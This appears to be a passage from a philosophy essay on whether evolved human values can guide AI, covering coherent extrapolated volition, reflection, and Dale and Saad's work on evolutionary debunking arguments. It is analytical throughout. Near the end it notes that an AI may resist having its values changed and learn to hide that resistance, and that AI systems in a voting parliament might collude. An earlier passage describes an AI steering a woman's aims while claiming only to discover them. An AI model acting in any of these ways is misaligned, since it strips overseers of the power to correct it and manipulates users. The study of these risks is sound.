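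Dearnaley draws on coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. An AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wish to be. It would do this for humanity as a whole and adopt the desires that converged as its goal. Dearnaley considers this too vague to define human values, because nobody knows whether people's desires would converge or what they would converge on. He still uses a version of it for adaptations that misfire, and adds that the imagined people should also be "more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point.

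The contraceptive request shows a problem with this addition. Biologists call a trait maladaptive when it lowers fitness. By that standard, never having children is about as maladaptive as a decision can be, while a heart attack at eighty may make almost no difference to fitness. Yet Dearnaley's main example of a value that needs correction is the love of sugar and fat, and his reason is that people do not want to die. That reason relies on what people care about when they reflect, not on fitness. If selection now favours a direct desire for children, a more evolved version of the woman might want the baby she is trying to avoid, and an AI that consulted that version would give her bad advice.

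One commenter on the post said that the proposal seemed to continue coherent extrapolated volition rather than replace it. Yudkowsky's idea needs a way to identify the values that the AI will extrapolate. Dearnaley's proposal supplies one, but it still has to extrapolate those values to situations our ancestors never faced. Dearnaley replied that reflecting on our values is itself a human adaptation. He thought Yudkowsky treated reflection as the whole answer, when it is only a necessary part that matters mainly where other adaptations fail. But he conceded that it would have been more accurate to present his proposal as an addition to Yudkowsky's idea and a foundation for it than as an alternative.

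Another commenter objected that evolutionary psychology would push an AI towards tribalism, because concern for all humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley agreed that this was true of life on the savannah, but argued that in a world of eight billion people, some of them in nuclear-armed alliances, an intelligent person should count the whole species as her tribe. The commenter answered that technologically advanced tribalists were destroying one another at that moment.

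This objection is the more serious of the two. If evolved loyalties favour a small group, an AI could learn them accurately and still treat outsiders badly. The reply gives a good reason to extend those loyalties, but it comes from thinking about nuclear war and extinction, which our ancestors never had to consider. Dearnaley also appeals to an evolved sense of fairness, which he thinks favours counting every member of society equally. That sense may be real, but someone still has to decide who belongs to the society. So whom the AI counts depends much more on reflection than his definition suggests.

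### Authority over reflection

The psychologist Keith Stanovich defends the priority of reflection in his book *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). Like Dennett, he starts from Dawkins's picture of living things as survival machines. He thinks a person's goals usually overlap with those of her genes, as when she avoids a snake and so protects both herself and her genes. When the goals conflict, he argues, rationality requires her to pursue her own, even if this lowers her fitness. He also thinks that fast, automatic responses are more closely tied to the genes' old goals, and that slower analytical thought serves the person better.

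Stanovich argues that people need to examine the goals they have learned as well as those they have inherited, even when those goals feel like their own, because memes can spread without benefiting the people who copy them. The woman making the contraceptive request, for example, might have decided against children only because her friends disapprove of parenthood, and she might reject that reason if she thought about it. An AI that served her reflective aims could ask about her reasons without assuming that she wants a child.

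The case for putting people before their genes does not depend on Stanovich's account of fast and slow thinking. An unwanted pregnancy would be bad for the woman, who would have to bring up the child, but nothing is good or bad for her genes in that way. She may have reasons to make sacrifices for other people, but the spread of her genes is not a reason for her unless she cares about it.

People can use an ability for purposes other than the one it evolved for. An accountant who works out someone's taxes is not misusing the ability to count, even if it evolved for sharing food. A defender of evolved function could appeal to Dearnaley's claim that reflection is an adaptation, and the ability to resist an impulse may have spread because it raised fitness. But that would not show that people are serving fitness whenever they reflect.

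Even if reflection is an adaptation, that does not give it authority either. Cravings and tribal hostility also evolved, so they would have the same authority if an evolved origin were enough. The case for reflection has to rest on what people can do with it. The woman can think about her sudden tenderness towards a friend's baby, ask whether it would last, and decide how much it should matter, but she cannot use the tenderness to examine her decision in the same way.

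Reflection has weaknesses too. Sotala notes that people may reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they consider moral dilemmas. If one side of a dilemma comes to feel right, the intuitions behind the other side may weaken, which can affect how a person settles the next dilemma. The woman might end up with different aims depending on whether she first talks to a contented mother or an exhausted one, and she would sincerely stand by either set. An AI that chose what she heard first could influence her aims while claiming only to discover them. Sotala would allow such nudging only in directions that a person's current values endorse. The woman may prefer to resolve the conflict without the AI's help.

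This is a problem for coherent extrapolated volition, which requires the reflections of billions of people to converge. It is less of a problem for an AI that helps one person with one decision. The AI can tell her about both mothers without knowing what she would believe at the end of all possible reflection.

### When an evolutionary origin counts against a value

The argument with two premises uses the evolutionary origin of a desire as a guide to what an AI should promote. Evolutionary debunking arguments instead use the origins of people's values to cast doubt on them. In Dale and Saad's example, you believe that baobabs are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have good reason to hold it, because the pill would have made you believe it either way.

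Debunkers think natural selection affected our values in a similar way, favouring attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were correct. Sharon Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that this is a problem for realists, who believe there are truths about value independent of anyone's attitudes. A realist might say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, but Street considers this explanation scientifically unacceptable. Some philosophers use debunking arguments more narrowly, against the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

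Debunking arguments threaten beliefs about value more directly than they threaten desires. A belief that retribution is right can be unjustified, but a craving for cake is not a belief, so explaining its origin does not show that it is mistaken. If evolution explains why someone wants a child, it does not follow that she should stop wanting one. The arguments could still change what people want. Dale and Saad point out that people may want their values to take account of the best evidence, including evidence about evolution. An AI that served those people's informed preferences would have to consider debunking arguments.

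The most ambitious debunking argument concludes that all our values are deeply and irreparably mistaken. If it were sound, nobody could even make a reasonable guess about what an AI should do. Dale and Saad observe that telling the AI to follow the true moral theory would not help, because the judgement that it should do so is one of the values in question. They ask how an AI should respond to such arguments, given that experts disagree about them, and do not try to decide whether any of them is sound.

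They answer that an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little. A wrong response to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, even one that had been safe, while a correct response would not be enough to make a dangerous AI safe, since it could still be dangerous in other ways. If an AI keeps a mistaken value, people may be able to correct it later, as long as it doesn't cause a catastrophe first.

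Developers might avoid the problem by keeping debunking arguments away from the AI. Dale and Saad think this would probably fail with a very capable system. The premises of the arguments are scattered through the text such systems learn from, and a system with internet access could find them again. It might also notice that developers had hidden the arguments from it and conclude that they must be good.

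Training an AI to accept some debunking arguments also has risks. For example, developers might teach it to reject a bias in favour of humans because the bias comes from tribal instincts. It might then reject other values with the same origin, including the importance of friends and family. If a mother asked for help saving for her daughter's education, it might tell her to give the money to strangers. Many people would agree with rejecting the bias but be appalled by this advice, and it is hard to give an AI a precise rule that separates the two cases.

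Dale and Saad therefore want people to be able to correct an AI's mistakes. Developers could train the AI to ask a human for approval before any high-stakes action, instead of training it to find the right response to every debunking argument. This may be difficult, because a system with almost any set of values has some reason to prevent people from changing them. If developers punish the resistance they detect, the system may learn to hide it.

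They also suggest a parliament of AI systems that think in different ways. Its members could act only when a majority, or perhaps all of them, agreed. A debunking argument that persuaded one member would probably not persuade all the others, so the parliament would usually do nothing. As a simple test, they imagine three copies of the language model GPT-4, one trained to respond as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral duties and one as a defender of common sense. Researchers would give them invented evidence that our belief that early death is bad has a discreditable origin. The models would then vote on whether to kill a fictional person in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing.

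The proposal is sensible where delay is safe, but as Dale and Saad acknowledge, it is much less attractive in combat or on a motorway, where doing nothing can be fatal. The AIs involved might also influence one another or collude. Three copies of one model may share weaknesses even if further training gives them different moral outlooks, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between separately built systems. An AI that helps a woman choose a contraceptive needs less elaborate protection, because she can reject its advice before it does any harm, as long as it gives her accurate information and leaves the choice to her.
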